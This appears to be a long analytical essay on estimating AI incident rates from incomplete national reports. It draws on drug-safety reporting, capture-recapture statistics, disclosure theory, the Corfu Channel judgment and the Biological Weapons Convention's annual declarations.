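### Comparing drugs without knowing the rate

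Regulators can't calculate a drug's risk from VigiBase, because it doesn't record every adverse reaction or how many people took the drug. Alorfi, Aldabbagh and colleagues, in *Global pharmacovigilance overview of adverse drug reactions associated with propofol*, therefore treat their counts for the anaesthetic as a description of reporting, not a measure of its risk. *Communicating dermatologic drug safety* found 4,793 US reports on the skin drug dapsone and 699 British ones, but did not interpret the gap as a difference in risk. In any case, nearly 45% of the reports in the US database came from abroad.

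What analysts do instead is look at the mix of reactions reported for each drug. They ask whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, 30 of which mention liver injury, and a million reports about other drugs, 5,000 of which mention it. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the PRR is 6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.2 to 8.5. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a drug and a reaction as a signal if the lower end of that interval is above 1 and at least five reports support the link, so this pair would easily qualify.

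The method is useful because some of the under-reporting cancels out. If doctors report only one in twenty of the new drug's reactions, regardless of the type of reaction, the 30 and the 1,000 shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The number of patients who took the drug also cancels out.

Underreporting stops cancelling out when people report some reactions more readily than others. Suppose a drug has no special effect on the liver, and 5 of its 1,000 reports mention liver injury, giving a PRR of 1. After a newspaper story links the drug to liver injury, doctors start reporting three times as many of those cases. Now 15 of 1,010 reports mention liver injury, the PRR is about 3, and the drug meets the test for a signal even though it has harmed no one new. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy*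 discusses a possible real example of this "notoriety bias", a rare brain infection in patients taking the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab. Intense coverage of those cases has probably made doctors more likely to report them. This is one reason specialists call such a result a signal rather than an increased risk.

The method can also miss a dangerous drug. If a medicine doubles the risk of every reaction, each reaction keeps its usual share of the reports and every PRR stays near 1.

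For AI, a similar calculation could show that deleted files make up an unusually large share of the reports about one coding agent, which an engineer would find useful. It would not show whether the agent deletes files more often than its competitors do, or whether agents are safer in one country than in another. It also can't be done for a country that sends no reports.

### Estimating the unseen total from two lists

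Unlike disproportionality analysis, which avoids the reporting probability, capture-recapture estimates it from the overlap between two lists. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what fraction of the next catch is marked.

Suppose a regulator has a list of 40 AI incidents and a journalist has a list of 25, covering the same country and year. The regulator's list includes 10 of the journalist's 25, or 40%. If the journalist's list is a fair sample of all incidents, the regulator caught about 40% of them, and the total is about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 55 different incidents.

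This simple estimate tends to run high when the lists are short, and it fails completely if nothing overlaps, since it then divides by zero. The Chapman estimator corrects for this:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. With 40, 25 and 10, the formula gives 41 × 26 ÷ 11 − 1, or about 96 incidents. The two lists together contain 55 different incidents, so about 41 are on neither. This estimate is based on only ten matches, and the usual variance formula gives a standard error of about 18, so a rough 95% interval for the total runs from 60 to 132.

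Matching is difficult in practice because the two lists may describe the same event differently. If the analyst overlooks two of the ten matches, the estimate rises to 117. Panajotovikj and Mestres had the same problem with duplicate drug reports. They counted two reports as duplicates if the reports agreed on every compared field, such as the drug, reaction, age and sex, but allowed a single missing entry or one-character difference in certain fields. They acknowledge that such rules can discard genuine reports and miss duplicates.

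More seriously, both lists may tend to include the same events. In the next example, 200 incidents happened, half conspicuous and half obscure. Each list independently includes 60% of the conspicuous incidents and 10% of the obscure ones.

| Kind of incident | Happened | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 70 | 70 | 37 |

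The Chapman estimate is 71 × 71 ÷ 38 − 1, or about 132. The lists contain 103 different incidents, so the method accounts for only 29 of the 97 missing incidents. The overlap is large because both lists contain mostly conspicuous incidents, and the analyst mistakes this for thorough coverage. Treating the two kinds separately gives a better estimate of about 100 conspicuous incidents and 60 obscure ones. But the second figure depends on a single incident that appears on both lists, and the analyst has to know in advance which incidents are obscure.

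The formula is even less reliable when lists copy from each other. After removing duplicates, Panajotovikj and Mestres found 39.5 million reports in VigiBase, 20.3 million in the main US drug database and about 11.1 million in both. The formula would turn these numbers into a total of about 72 million, with two thirds of it in the two databases, whereas Hazell and Shakir's median implies that reporting systems catch about 6%. The formula fails here because the United States passes its reports on to VigiBase and the two databases cover different populations.

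The estimate can also be far too high if companies send each incident to one of two agencies and never to both, because the two lists then have little overlap. The calculation also leaves out incidents that neither list could ever catch, such as those inside a secret military laboratory. Independent lists of AI incidents exist, but many draw on the same news stories, which pushes any estimate down.

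### When more reports mean better detection

Reports can rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with safety, as they did in Tanzania. The national centre entered 2,369 reports into VigiBase in the year before a training programme for the country's health workers and 14,512 in the year after, according to *Development, assessment and educational impact of a blended e-learning training program*. A separate Tanzanian programme to stimulate reporting took place at about the same time, so it is hard to say which of the two caused the increase.

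The extra reports were overwhelmingly about minor reactions. Reports of serious ones fell from 315 to 197, so the system may not have become any better at catching them. Reports also rose in two other countries, from 717 to 1,222 in Eswatini and from 13,284 to 15,986 in Nigeria, but vaccines accounted for 86% of the later reports in both, and reports about other medicines fell.

The same pattern appears in richer countries. *Trends in adverse drug reaction reporting in eight selected countries* (2025) found that reporting rates rose significantly in seven of them between 2012 and 2022. In five of the eight, serious reports fell relative to minor ones.

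Health agencies treat a high number of reports as an achievement. One WHO indicator of vaccine safety monitoring sets a minimum number of serious events that a country should report per million people. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* records that 92 of 215 countries and territories met this target in 2022. Another 97 reported no serious events, which the WHO does not treat as evidence that their vaccines were the safest.

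A fall in reports needs the same caution. China supplied 8.3% of VigiBase's reports in 2020–2022, about a million. In 2023–2025 it was no longer among the top three countries, so its share was at most 3.9%, or about 400,000 reports, according to figures in Romanov, Baidikova and colleagues (2026), in *Global Pharmacovigilance*. They don't explain the drop, which could have several causes, including a change in what China sends. They note that more reports about a medicine may reflect a working monitoring system or wider use.

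Hospitals provide a more direct test, because researchers can compare incident reports with what staff say about their workplace. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined reports from acute hospitals in England. Hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have better safety culture scores in a national staff survey and better risk management ratings. But reporting rates had no apparent association with death rates, even after adjustment for each hospital's mix of patients.

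Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) reached a similar result with 5.9 million reports in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* Reporting was higher where staff said their employer kept reports confidential and gave feedback, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.26, and even the strongest correlation accounts for about 7% of the variation between hospitals. They found no significant link between reporting rates and mortality or patient satisfaction, and advised against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

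The popular claim that hospitals reporting more incidents are safer therefore goes beyond the evidence. A good safety culture probably encourages reporting, but a hospital with few reports may still be safe, and one with many may have both honest staff and many accidents. These studies also can't rule out a safety benefit that death rates don't show, since most reported incidents cause no harm.

### Using these figures for AI

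Multiplying every country's reported AI incidents by 17, based on the 94% figure, would not give a reliable count. State A in the ten-state example reported 12 incidents. Using the middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates, the true number could be anywhere from 67 to 600, even assuming that AI incidents go unreported about as often as side effects do.

There are reasons to doubt that they do. A patient with a rash knows that something is wrong and can usually name the medicine, while someone refused a loan may never learn that a model made the decision. But software can record everything an agent does, which no doctor can do for a patient, so a developer that searches its logs could detect far more than 6% of incidents. Also, a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting on a product someone else made, while an AI developer is often reporting on its own.

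Measuring the reporting rate for AI incidents would require a study like the Czech one. Independent reviewers would read a random sample of complete agent logs, count the incidents using the same definition as the reporting rule, and check how many the developer had reported. They would need to do this for each country and each broad type of incident, because drug studies found very different reporting rates even among severe reactions. Developers would also have to keep the logs and let the reviewers choose the sample. If a country refused access, the reviewers could not measure its reporting rate.

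Better detection was a plausible explanation for the rise in Tanzania's reports because a training programme had just taken place and the country's medicines could hardly have changed much in a year. AI agents and the amount of work they do can change a great deal in that time, so attributing a rise in AI incident reports to better detection requires different evidence. If a country's reports rise sixfold after it introduces a reporting duty, an analyst would need at least the hours its agents worked, and preferably log reviews from before and after, to tell how much of the increase came from the duty.

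## What a blank report tells you

An analyst without access to developers' logs often has only the form a government sent, with the box for serious incidents left blank. A blank box can still be evidence. Whether it suggests that incidents occurred or that they didn't, and how strongly, depends on how often states with incidents leave the box blank compared with states without them.

### One empty box, three readings

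Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state had at least one serious AI incident last year, and then receives a blank report from it. Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happened divided by the chance that it didn't. A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of a blank if there was an incident ÷ chance of a blank if there was none)

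The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, a blank report raises the estimated chance that an incident happened, and if it is below 1, the blank lowers it. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such a signal "neutral". The chances in this table are invented, but each row describes a plausible habit among officials.

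| What officials usually do | Chance of a blank after an incident | Chance of a blank after a quiet year | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an incident, given a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the box whatever happened | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 27% |
| Fill in the box only if there was an incident | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 4% |
| Write "none" after a quiet year | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 72% |

If officials often leave the incident box blank whether or not anything happened, as many do on the biological weapons declarations, a blank is almost no evidence either way. If they fill it in only to report incidents, a blank works as an informal nil report, meaning a statement that there were none. Where ministries normally send explicit nil reports, a missing one stands out.

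If an analyst doesn't know which habit a state has and all three seem equally likely, the right method is to average the chances of a blank in each column before dividing. That gives 0.5 ÷ 0.67, a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and a new probability of about 24%. Averaging the three final probabilities would give 34%, which is too high because it treats the three habits as still equally likely after a blank. Blanks are rare where nil reports are the norm, so a blank makes that habit less likely.

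Past forms from the same state are probably the best guide to what a blank means. If a ministry filed nil reports for five years and then left the box empty, the 72% figure applies, but if it has never filled in the box, another blank means little. Analysts also shouldn't count repeated blanks as separate evidence. Two independent blanks with a ratio of 6 each would raise the probability from 30% to 94%, but an office with no staff this year will probably have none next year, so its second blank may add almost nothing.

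The starting probability also matters. An analyst might start from 1% for a state that barely uses AI agents. A blank would raise that only to about 6%, even where nil reports are the norm.

### How silence becomes an admission

Economic theory has a much stronger result, which is that under some conditions silence amounts to admitting the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with the example of a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could truthfully have written "at least three" and charged more. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because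 a seller with seven would have promised seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well print the true number.

By the same reasoning, states may have to report one after another. Suppose five states had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents. Each knows its own number, can prove it for free and wants to look safe. Readers know the five numbers but not which state has which.

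1. If nobody reports, readers assume that each state had the average, 2. The states with 0 and 1 would look better if they reported, so they do.
2. The silent states now have 2, 3 and 4 incidents, an average of 3. The state with 2 gains by reporting.
3. The average for the remaining pair is 3.5, so the state with 3 reports too.
4. Only the state with 4 is still silent, and readers know its number as surely as if it had reported.

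Milgrom reached the same conclusion for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. In his main version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that the salesman would withhold only unfavourable data, so the salesman does best to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

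Milgrom also mentions an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He sets it aside because a buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise information. This outcome is more plausible with government forms, because ministries have little reason to fill in declarations carefully if a secretariat files them and nobody reads them.

Both proofs also rely on readers being able to check what a seller discloses, which is easier for apples than for incidents. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which isn't. A state that reports four incidents can supply logs and dates. A state that had none must show that nothing happened anywhere on its territory, which is much more like proving the doctor's claim. The safest state, which should disclose first according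 to the proofs, therefore has the hardest claim to prove.

Grossman proposes a warranty for claims that buyers can't check. A carmaker may be unable to prove a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A government could similarly back a nil report by promising to compensate foreign victims of any incident it failed to declare.

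### Conditions that let silence hide bad news

If states' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), only a state with a score of 0 stays silent under Grossman's conditions.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure is costly, so a manager publishes only news that is good enough to justify the cost. A higher fixed cost raises that threshold, as Richardson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Suppose a state that reports loses the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because the form reveals commercial secrets. States below 20 then stay silent, and their average score is 10. A state at 20 gains nothing by reporting, because the loss would also leave it with 10. If the loss rises to 25 points, every state below 50 stays silent, and readers can't tell a state with a middling record from the worst one.

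Richarson also cites Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more damage. Common definitions of an incident and published agent-hours might therefore lead to more reports. The harm from disclosing can also shrink with time. *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides by Zhu, connects this decline with firms' delays in reporting accounting numbers. A state might similarly wait to disclose an incident until the faulty system is out of use, so silence after one month is weaker evidence than silence after three years.

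Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price, even though releasing them would not affect future earnings. One explanation is that shareholders can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Similarly, a state that monitors its AI systems and finds incidents could report nothing and be mistaken for a state that doesn't monitor them.

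In the score example, a state that knows its score stays silent if that score is below the average for all silent states. States that don't know their scores also stay silent, and their average of 50 raises that overall average. If a share *q* of states know their scores, the threshold below which they stay silent is 100 × √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| States that know their own score | Informed states stay silent below | Share of silent states that are hiding a score |
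|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 96% | 17 | 80% |

In the middle row, a quarter of all states don't know their scores, and another quarter know theirs and hide them. The first group averages 50 and the second about 17, so silent states average 33, which is the threshold. As monitoring spreads, silence becomes rarer and more suspicious. To learn something from silence, a programme could therefore start by paying for monitoring in states that have none.

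Finally, the argument holds only if readers are sceptical. If readers assume that silent states have an average score of 50, every state below 50 can safely say nothing. The true average of the silent states is then 25, half of what readers assume.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found such excessive trust in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then chose an action. Theory predicts that senders will disclose, but they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

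Feedback would help readers correct their estimates. Suppose they learn at the end of the year that the silent states averaged 25, and use that figure the next year. Then only states below 25 stay silent, and they average 12.5. The readers' error halves every year, from 25 points in the first year to less than 1 point in the sixth.

An experimenter can tell players what the sender withheld. Readers of national AI incident reports may never find out what a country withheld, so they could go on interpreting blank reports too generously for decades. Regulators who read these reports professionally may be warier than laboratory players, but they also get much less feedback.

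### What one court inferred from silence

Judges face a similar problem when one government controls both the place where something happened and most of the evidence. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 45 sailors and wounded 42, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Three weeks later, the British swept the channel and cut 22 moored mines. Albania denied knowing about them.

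*The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, holds that a government's control of territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there, or shift the burden of proof. But other states may ask that government for an explanation, and it can't just reply that it knows nothing. Because its control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Inferences from that evidence must still "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

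The Court relied partly on how Albania had behaved. Albania had watched the channel closely and fired towards British cruisers in May. After the sweep, it protested against the British ships but not against the mines, although laying them without its consent would have gravely violated its sovereignty. It didn't warn shipping or open an inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission immediately. In likelihood-ratio terms, Albania's silence about the mines was strong evidence that it knew of them, because a government that had known nothing would probably have complained loudly.

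The other evidence was physical. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area. In January 1949 the experts tested what a look-out could notice on a moonless night, using a small motor ship with no lights. Observers heard its motor from 1,800 metres away and could see it from up to about 1,900 metres.

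The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. A look-out had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court rejected Britain's more serious charge that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay the mines, because a charge that serious needed stronger evidence.

This is only modest support for holding a blank AI report against a state. Everyone in the Corfu case knew that there had been explosions, and the dispute was over who knew about the mines. With a blank report, readers don't know whether anything happened. The standard of proof is also far higher than a blank can usually meet. The Court didn't define reasonable doubt numerically, but if it meant a 5% chance of error, an analyst starting from a 30% probability would need a likelihood ratio of about 44, while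 the most incriminating blank in the first table has a ratio of 6.

Britain's suspicion also didn't entitle it to gather the evidence itself. The judges ruled unanimously that the November sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though they relied on the mines it had found. They warned that a right to intervene to collect evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states.

### Should silence count against a state?

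A nil report takes one sentence to write. A government that won't write one is often the only government able to question the laboratories on its territory, and other countries bear part of the risk if something has gone wrong. Giving that government the benefit of the doubt also rewards its silence, because states that admit their incidents get bad publicity and silent states avoid it. In the score example, a reader who trusts silence lets everyone in the lower half hide their scores.

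Other governments can respond to a blank report without reaching a verdict. They can ask for an explanation, or postpone sharing a sensitive system, on much weaker evidence than a court needs. For instance, a lack of reports about AI incidents in China may be enough reason to ask questions, even when it is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

The first argument against drawing conclusions from silence is that a state may lack the capacity to report. Judge Zoričić, who dissented in the Corfu case, pointed out that Albania had a new government with no experience in international practice, and he thought it difficult to infer anything from its attitude. If only half of all states know their own safety scores, as in the top row of the second table, 71% of the silent ones have no score to hide, so a penalty for silence would fall mainly on them.

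Governments sometimes stay silent to protect legitimate secrets. The Court asked Britain for a set of naval orders, and Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. Although the judges gave much weight to Albania's silence, they did not hold Britain's refusal against it, because they had other evidence about what the British ships had done. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and did not open fire even after two of them struck mines. A government that withholds reports of incidents at its military AI laboratories usually gives outsiders no other evidence, so its claim of secrecy deserves less trust, though it may still be honest.

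Penalising states for gaps in their reports can also discourage disclosure. Suppose one state lists six incidents at private companies but leaves the military box empty, and another sends no form at all. An analyst who marks states down for visible gaps will criticise the first but not the second, because the second has no form to check. The first state may well decide to stop reporting.

Milgrom gives a milder rule for a buyer who can take in only part of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. If a form had room for only some sectors, readers could assume that an omitted sector was no safer than the least safe one declared, without assuming a catastrophe.

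Pressure to fill in the box may also lead officials to lie. Suppose that in the state where nil reports are the norm, officials who have had an incident admit it 35% of the time, leave a blank 60% of the time and file a false nil report 5% of the time. A nil report then lowers the probability of an incident from 30% to about 2%. Now suppose that a penalty eliminates blanks, and that of the officials who would have left a blank after an incident, half admit the incident and half file a false nil report. Admissions rise from 35% to 65%, but a nil report now leaves a 13% chance of an incident. If all of those officials lie instead, the chance is 22% and admissions stay at 35%. A penalty for blanks therefore works best alongside inspections or some other way to catch false nil reports.

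The case for asking a silent state to explain itself is much stronger than the case for punishing it. The form could make explanations routine by listing a few possible reasons for an empty box, such as a lack of monitoring or a security restriction. Governments could give false reasons, but other states could test some of them. For example, if a ministry says it lacks staff, other states could offer free help, and a refusal would weaken that excuse the following year.

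### Four inferences that fail

Each of these inferences can lead to a true conclusion, but none is valid without further information:

- *A blank means zero.* Anyone who adds up a column with empty cells in it makes this assumption, often without noticing. Where nil reports are the norm, it counts a state with a 72% chance of an incident as having had none.
- *Zero means safe.* A dangerous state with little AI activity will often have nothing to report. If it averages 0.4 reports a year and a state ten times safer averages 0.04, a nil report has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, and lowers a 30% suspicion that the state is the dangerous kind only to 23%.
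- *More reports mean more danger.* The state with more reports may simply use AI more, or catch more of its incidents. The opposite inference, that more reports mean more safety, is no better, as the English hospital studies suggest.
- *A rising count means a rising rate.* Reports also rise when agents work more hours or when developers get better at noticing incidents. A falling count can mislead in the same way, for example if developers have stopped reading their logs.

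## Biological weapons declarations: annual forms with many gaps

Governments have sent each other annual reports on their biological laboratories and defence programmes under the Biological Weapons Convention since 1987, but until 2021, never more than half of the states that had agreed to send them did so in any year. The treaty took effect in 1975 and bans its members from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. It had 189 members by September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

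The treaty has no inspectors and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, no international organisation to implement it. It has only a support unit in Geneva, which members agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state directly or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Governments spent years negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That left the annual reports as the treaty's only formal tool for transparency.

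### What the forms ask

BWC members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve scientific cooperation. These exchanges are called confidence-building measures (CBMs). The first reports covered laboratories, unusual outbreaks, publications and contacts between scientists, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). A 1991 conference added laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, and a 2011 conference dropped Form D, which covered scientific contacts. Reports are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. *Confidence Building Measures*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the six remaining subjects.

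| Form | What a state declares | What a complete answer can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards | Dangerous work in laboratories with lower containment |
| A, part 2 | National biological defence programmes | Military biological work in other countries |
| B | Outbreaks that seem to depart from the normal pattern | Outbreaks that officials consider normal |
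| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | Research that stays unpublished |
| E | Laws and regulations | How well the government enforces them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | Any current offensive programme |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people | Factories that make vaccines only for animals |

On a cover sheet, Form 0, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each subject. The first option is a nil report. The second means that an earlier answer still holds, so readers have to find that answer, which may be many years old, and any error in it carries over. Ten years of "nothing new" is little better evidence than the original declaration, because officials may have ticked the box each time without checking again.

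The support unit noted that states complete the "nothing new" box on the cover sheet (Form 0) in different ways, and that the sheet does not distinguish between two sub-questions in the first part of Form A. The same tick can therefore mean different things in two countries' reports.

A deeper problem is that Form A's wording, read literally, does not cover secret weapons laboratories. Under the 1986 agreement, governments were to declare laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials "for permitted purposes" or specialise in permitted activities, and a weapons laboratory's purpose is forbidden. A government that runs one can leave it out or describe it as something else. AI incident forms could have the same flaw if they covered only authorised deployments, since some of the worst incidents might involve unauthorised systems.

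### What the participation figures leave unknown

In 2021, 92 states reported, the first time half of the membership had done so. In 2024, the latest year with a complete count, 113 of 187 members reported, or about 60%. The figure of 113 comes from the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript of a meeting at which Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, briefed governments on the system. By 12 September 2025, 108 reports had arrived for that year's round, which was on course for a new record.

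These totals depend on the date of the count. Only 67 states met the April 2025 deadline. About 120 missed it, but 41 of those had reported by mid-September. Analysts should therefore wait several months before treating a missing report as a non-report, and should use the same cut-off date every year.

Feakes said that 35 member states had never reported by August 2025, down from 62 in 2020, while 63 had reported in each of the previous six years. The other 91 or so report irregularly or started recently. Missing a year is normal for these states, so a missing report is weak evidence of anything.

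A table of countries may also include some that never agreed to report. The BWC Implementation Support Unit counts 24 states in the Middle East region. Of these, 12 had reported in 2025 by September, seven were members that had not, and five, including Egypt, Israel and Syria, were not members. All 12 states without a report would look the same on a map, although only the seven members had agreed to submit one.

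The number of reports also doesn't indicate how much they contain. The treaty's members have encouraged newcomers to start with whichever forms they can complete and add others later, an approach that Japan has promoted. This is a sensible way to help small ministries, but a state that sends one form counts as a participant just like a state that sends all of them. The additional reports behind the rise from 92 to 113 could therefore be mostly detailed or mostly thin.

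There is no reliable official count of mostly empty reports. The support unit has no mandate to analyse what states write, and its statistics rely on cover sheets that states fill in inconsistently. Even a correct count would not show how many reports are incomplete, because a nearly empty report could be complete if it came from a small island with no high-containment laboratory, but not if it came from a country with a large biotechnology industry.

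Much of the recent growth probably came from training. Since 2022 the support unit has run 55 training activities on the forms, with 1,888 participants from 145 member states. Feakes attributed the increase largely to this outreach, and also to greater interest among governments. The outreach depends on voluntary contributions, and he warned that the progress could reverse if they stopped. A future fall in reports might therefore result from a loss of funding, even if laboratories' activities had not changed.

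Most reports are closed to the public. In 2025, about 65% of the states that had reported by August let only other members read their reports, which left roughly 36 public reports. The public share was similar between 2017 and 2021, at 35% to 40%. People interviewed by Shearer, Potter and colleagues for *BWC confidence-building measures* said that some governments may have chosen restriction years ago and never reconsidered, and that some may not know their reports are restricted, so restriction isn't good evidence that a state has something to hide.

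### Why governments report, and why others don't

Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed 53 experts between May 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 38 worked on or with national delegations to the treaty and 15 were independent. The researchers transcribed the interviews or took notes, sorted the responses into 73 themes, and focused on themes that came up often or divided the two groups.

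Many delegations valued the reports for what they learned about their own countries. To complete the forms, an official has to find out which ministries and laboratories work with dangerous organisms, and often discovers gaps in the law. Officials from poorer countries also saw the reports as a way to find partners for scientific cooperation. These benefits don't depend on anyone else reading the report. A national AI incident report could be useful in the same way, by making a government find out who runs AI agents on its territory.

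Governments also read the reports of particular countries, such as neighbours or states they suspect of forbidden work. But few officials read them often. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 officials responsible for the treaty in their countries. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other states' reports, and 29% said they never did. The sample was small and may not be representative, but these officials work with the forms as part of their job, so readership elsewhere in government is unlikely to be higher.

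Language is one obstacle, because states may write in any of the six official UN languages and the support unit has no budget for translation. One interviewee recalled estimates that translating everything by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. An online platform introduced in 2024 offers machine translation, but Shearer and colleagues note that it works only for public reports because it relies on outside software.

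The interviewees gave two main reasons why states don't report. First, governments disagree about whether they have to. The treaty doesn't mention the forms, and the conferences that created them called them "politically binding", which some delegations interpret as an obligation and others as an invitation. Second, some governments think reporting isn't worth the work. A country's first report takes the most work, because officials must find out which programmes count and who runs them, often across several ministries and private companies. The same few people may also have to write reports on health emergencies and on controls against the spread of weapons.

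Feakes added that in many countries, the official who fills in the forms has no legal power to demand information from other ministries. That official can report honestly and still omit a military laboratory because the defence ministry never answered. Someone compiling a national AI report without the legal power to demand information from companies would have a similar problem.

Many states keep reporting once they have begun. Of the 128 states that sent a first report by 2020, 88 reported in at least half of the following years through 2023. Excluding states that had reported consistently since the system's first five years, the figure is 54 of 90, or 60%. Shearer and colleagues take this as support for helping states through their first report. That advice is reasonable, but the figures don't measure how much such help would achieve, because the states that started on their own initiative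 may already have had more staff or more interest.

The study also has missing data. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with regular participants and only two with states that had reported rarely or never. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered. Its explanations for not reporting therefore come mostly from states that do report, and the others could have quite different reasons. The support unit also said in both 2022 and 2025 that it had received little information from non-participants about why they do not take part.

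### Doubts about what states declare

Interviewees distinguished between a report's accuracy, its completeness and its level of detail. Many worried that states omit or misstate information, deliberately or not. Several thought governments would share only what they wanted to, and were unlikely to include anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. If they are right, the forms are least likely to include the information other countries most need.

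Some errors in the declarations are unintentional. Countries differ in what they call biological defence, and terms change meaning in translation. Officials often write each report by updating the previous year's, so a laboratory left out of the first one could stay out for decades.

Shearer and colleagues argue that low participation, doubtful completeness and accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis have limited the forms' value from the beginning, citing a 2011 study by Hunger and Dingli. They also cite earlier calls for substantial changes to the forms, including Isla's 2007 catalogue of recommendations. Outside researchers can do only part of the missing analysis, because only roughly one third of reporting states make their reports public. Those states may well also fill in their forms more carefully than the others.

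A few interviewees thought the forms were outdated. The forms were largely designed in 1987 and 1991, when governments worried about large state programmes with large factories. Modern methods allow some of the same work on a much smaller scale, so floor space and staff numbers are now a weaker guide to what a laboratory can do. Some of the information, such as lists of scientific papers, is now easy to find online. An AI reporting form could become outdated much faster, for example if it covered the size of training runs when the danger came from large numbers of cheap agents.

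### The Soviet Union's completed forms

Russia told the other treaty members in August 2025 that it had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987 and that it volunteers more information than the forms require. For the first five of those years, the Soviet Union submitted the reports while running a vast secret biological weapons programme. It had helped negotiate the treaty and was one of the three governments that held its official texts, but had then expanded its weapons work, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

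The early forms made offensive programmes easy to conceal because they covered laboratories, outbreaks, publications and contacts but had no question about such programmes. A Soviet official could report an institute's permitted research and leave out its weapons work.

Other governments learned about the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what it did. Physical evidence came in the 1990s, when American specialists visited a plant at Stepnogorsk that the Soviet Union had built to produce anthrax for weapons in wartime. After the Soviet Union broke up, the plant belonged to Kazakhstan, whose government let them in.

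Russia was much more candid in its 1992 report. On the new Form F, it declared that the Soviet Union and then Russia had run an offensive programme from 1946 to March 1992. By this account, the programme had continued for 17 years after the treaty took effect and through all five earlier annual exchanges.

American and British officials still thought Russia's 1992 declaration was incomplete and understated the programme's scale. That September, the three governments agreed to visit each other's biological sites to settle their doubts. They visited civilian sites, but Russia's main military laboratories stayed closed and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. The US government has long maintained that Russia's later declarations do not show whether it fully dismantled the programme, while Russia says it complies with the treaty.

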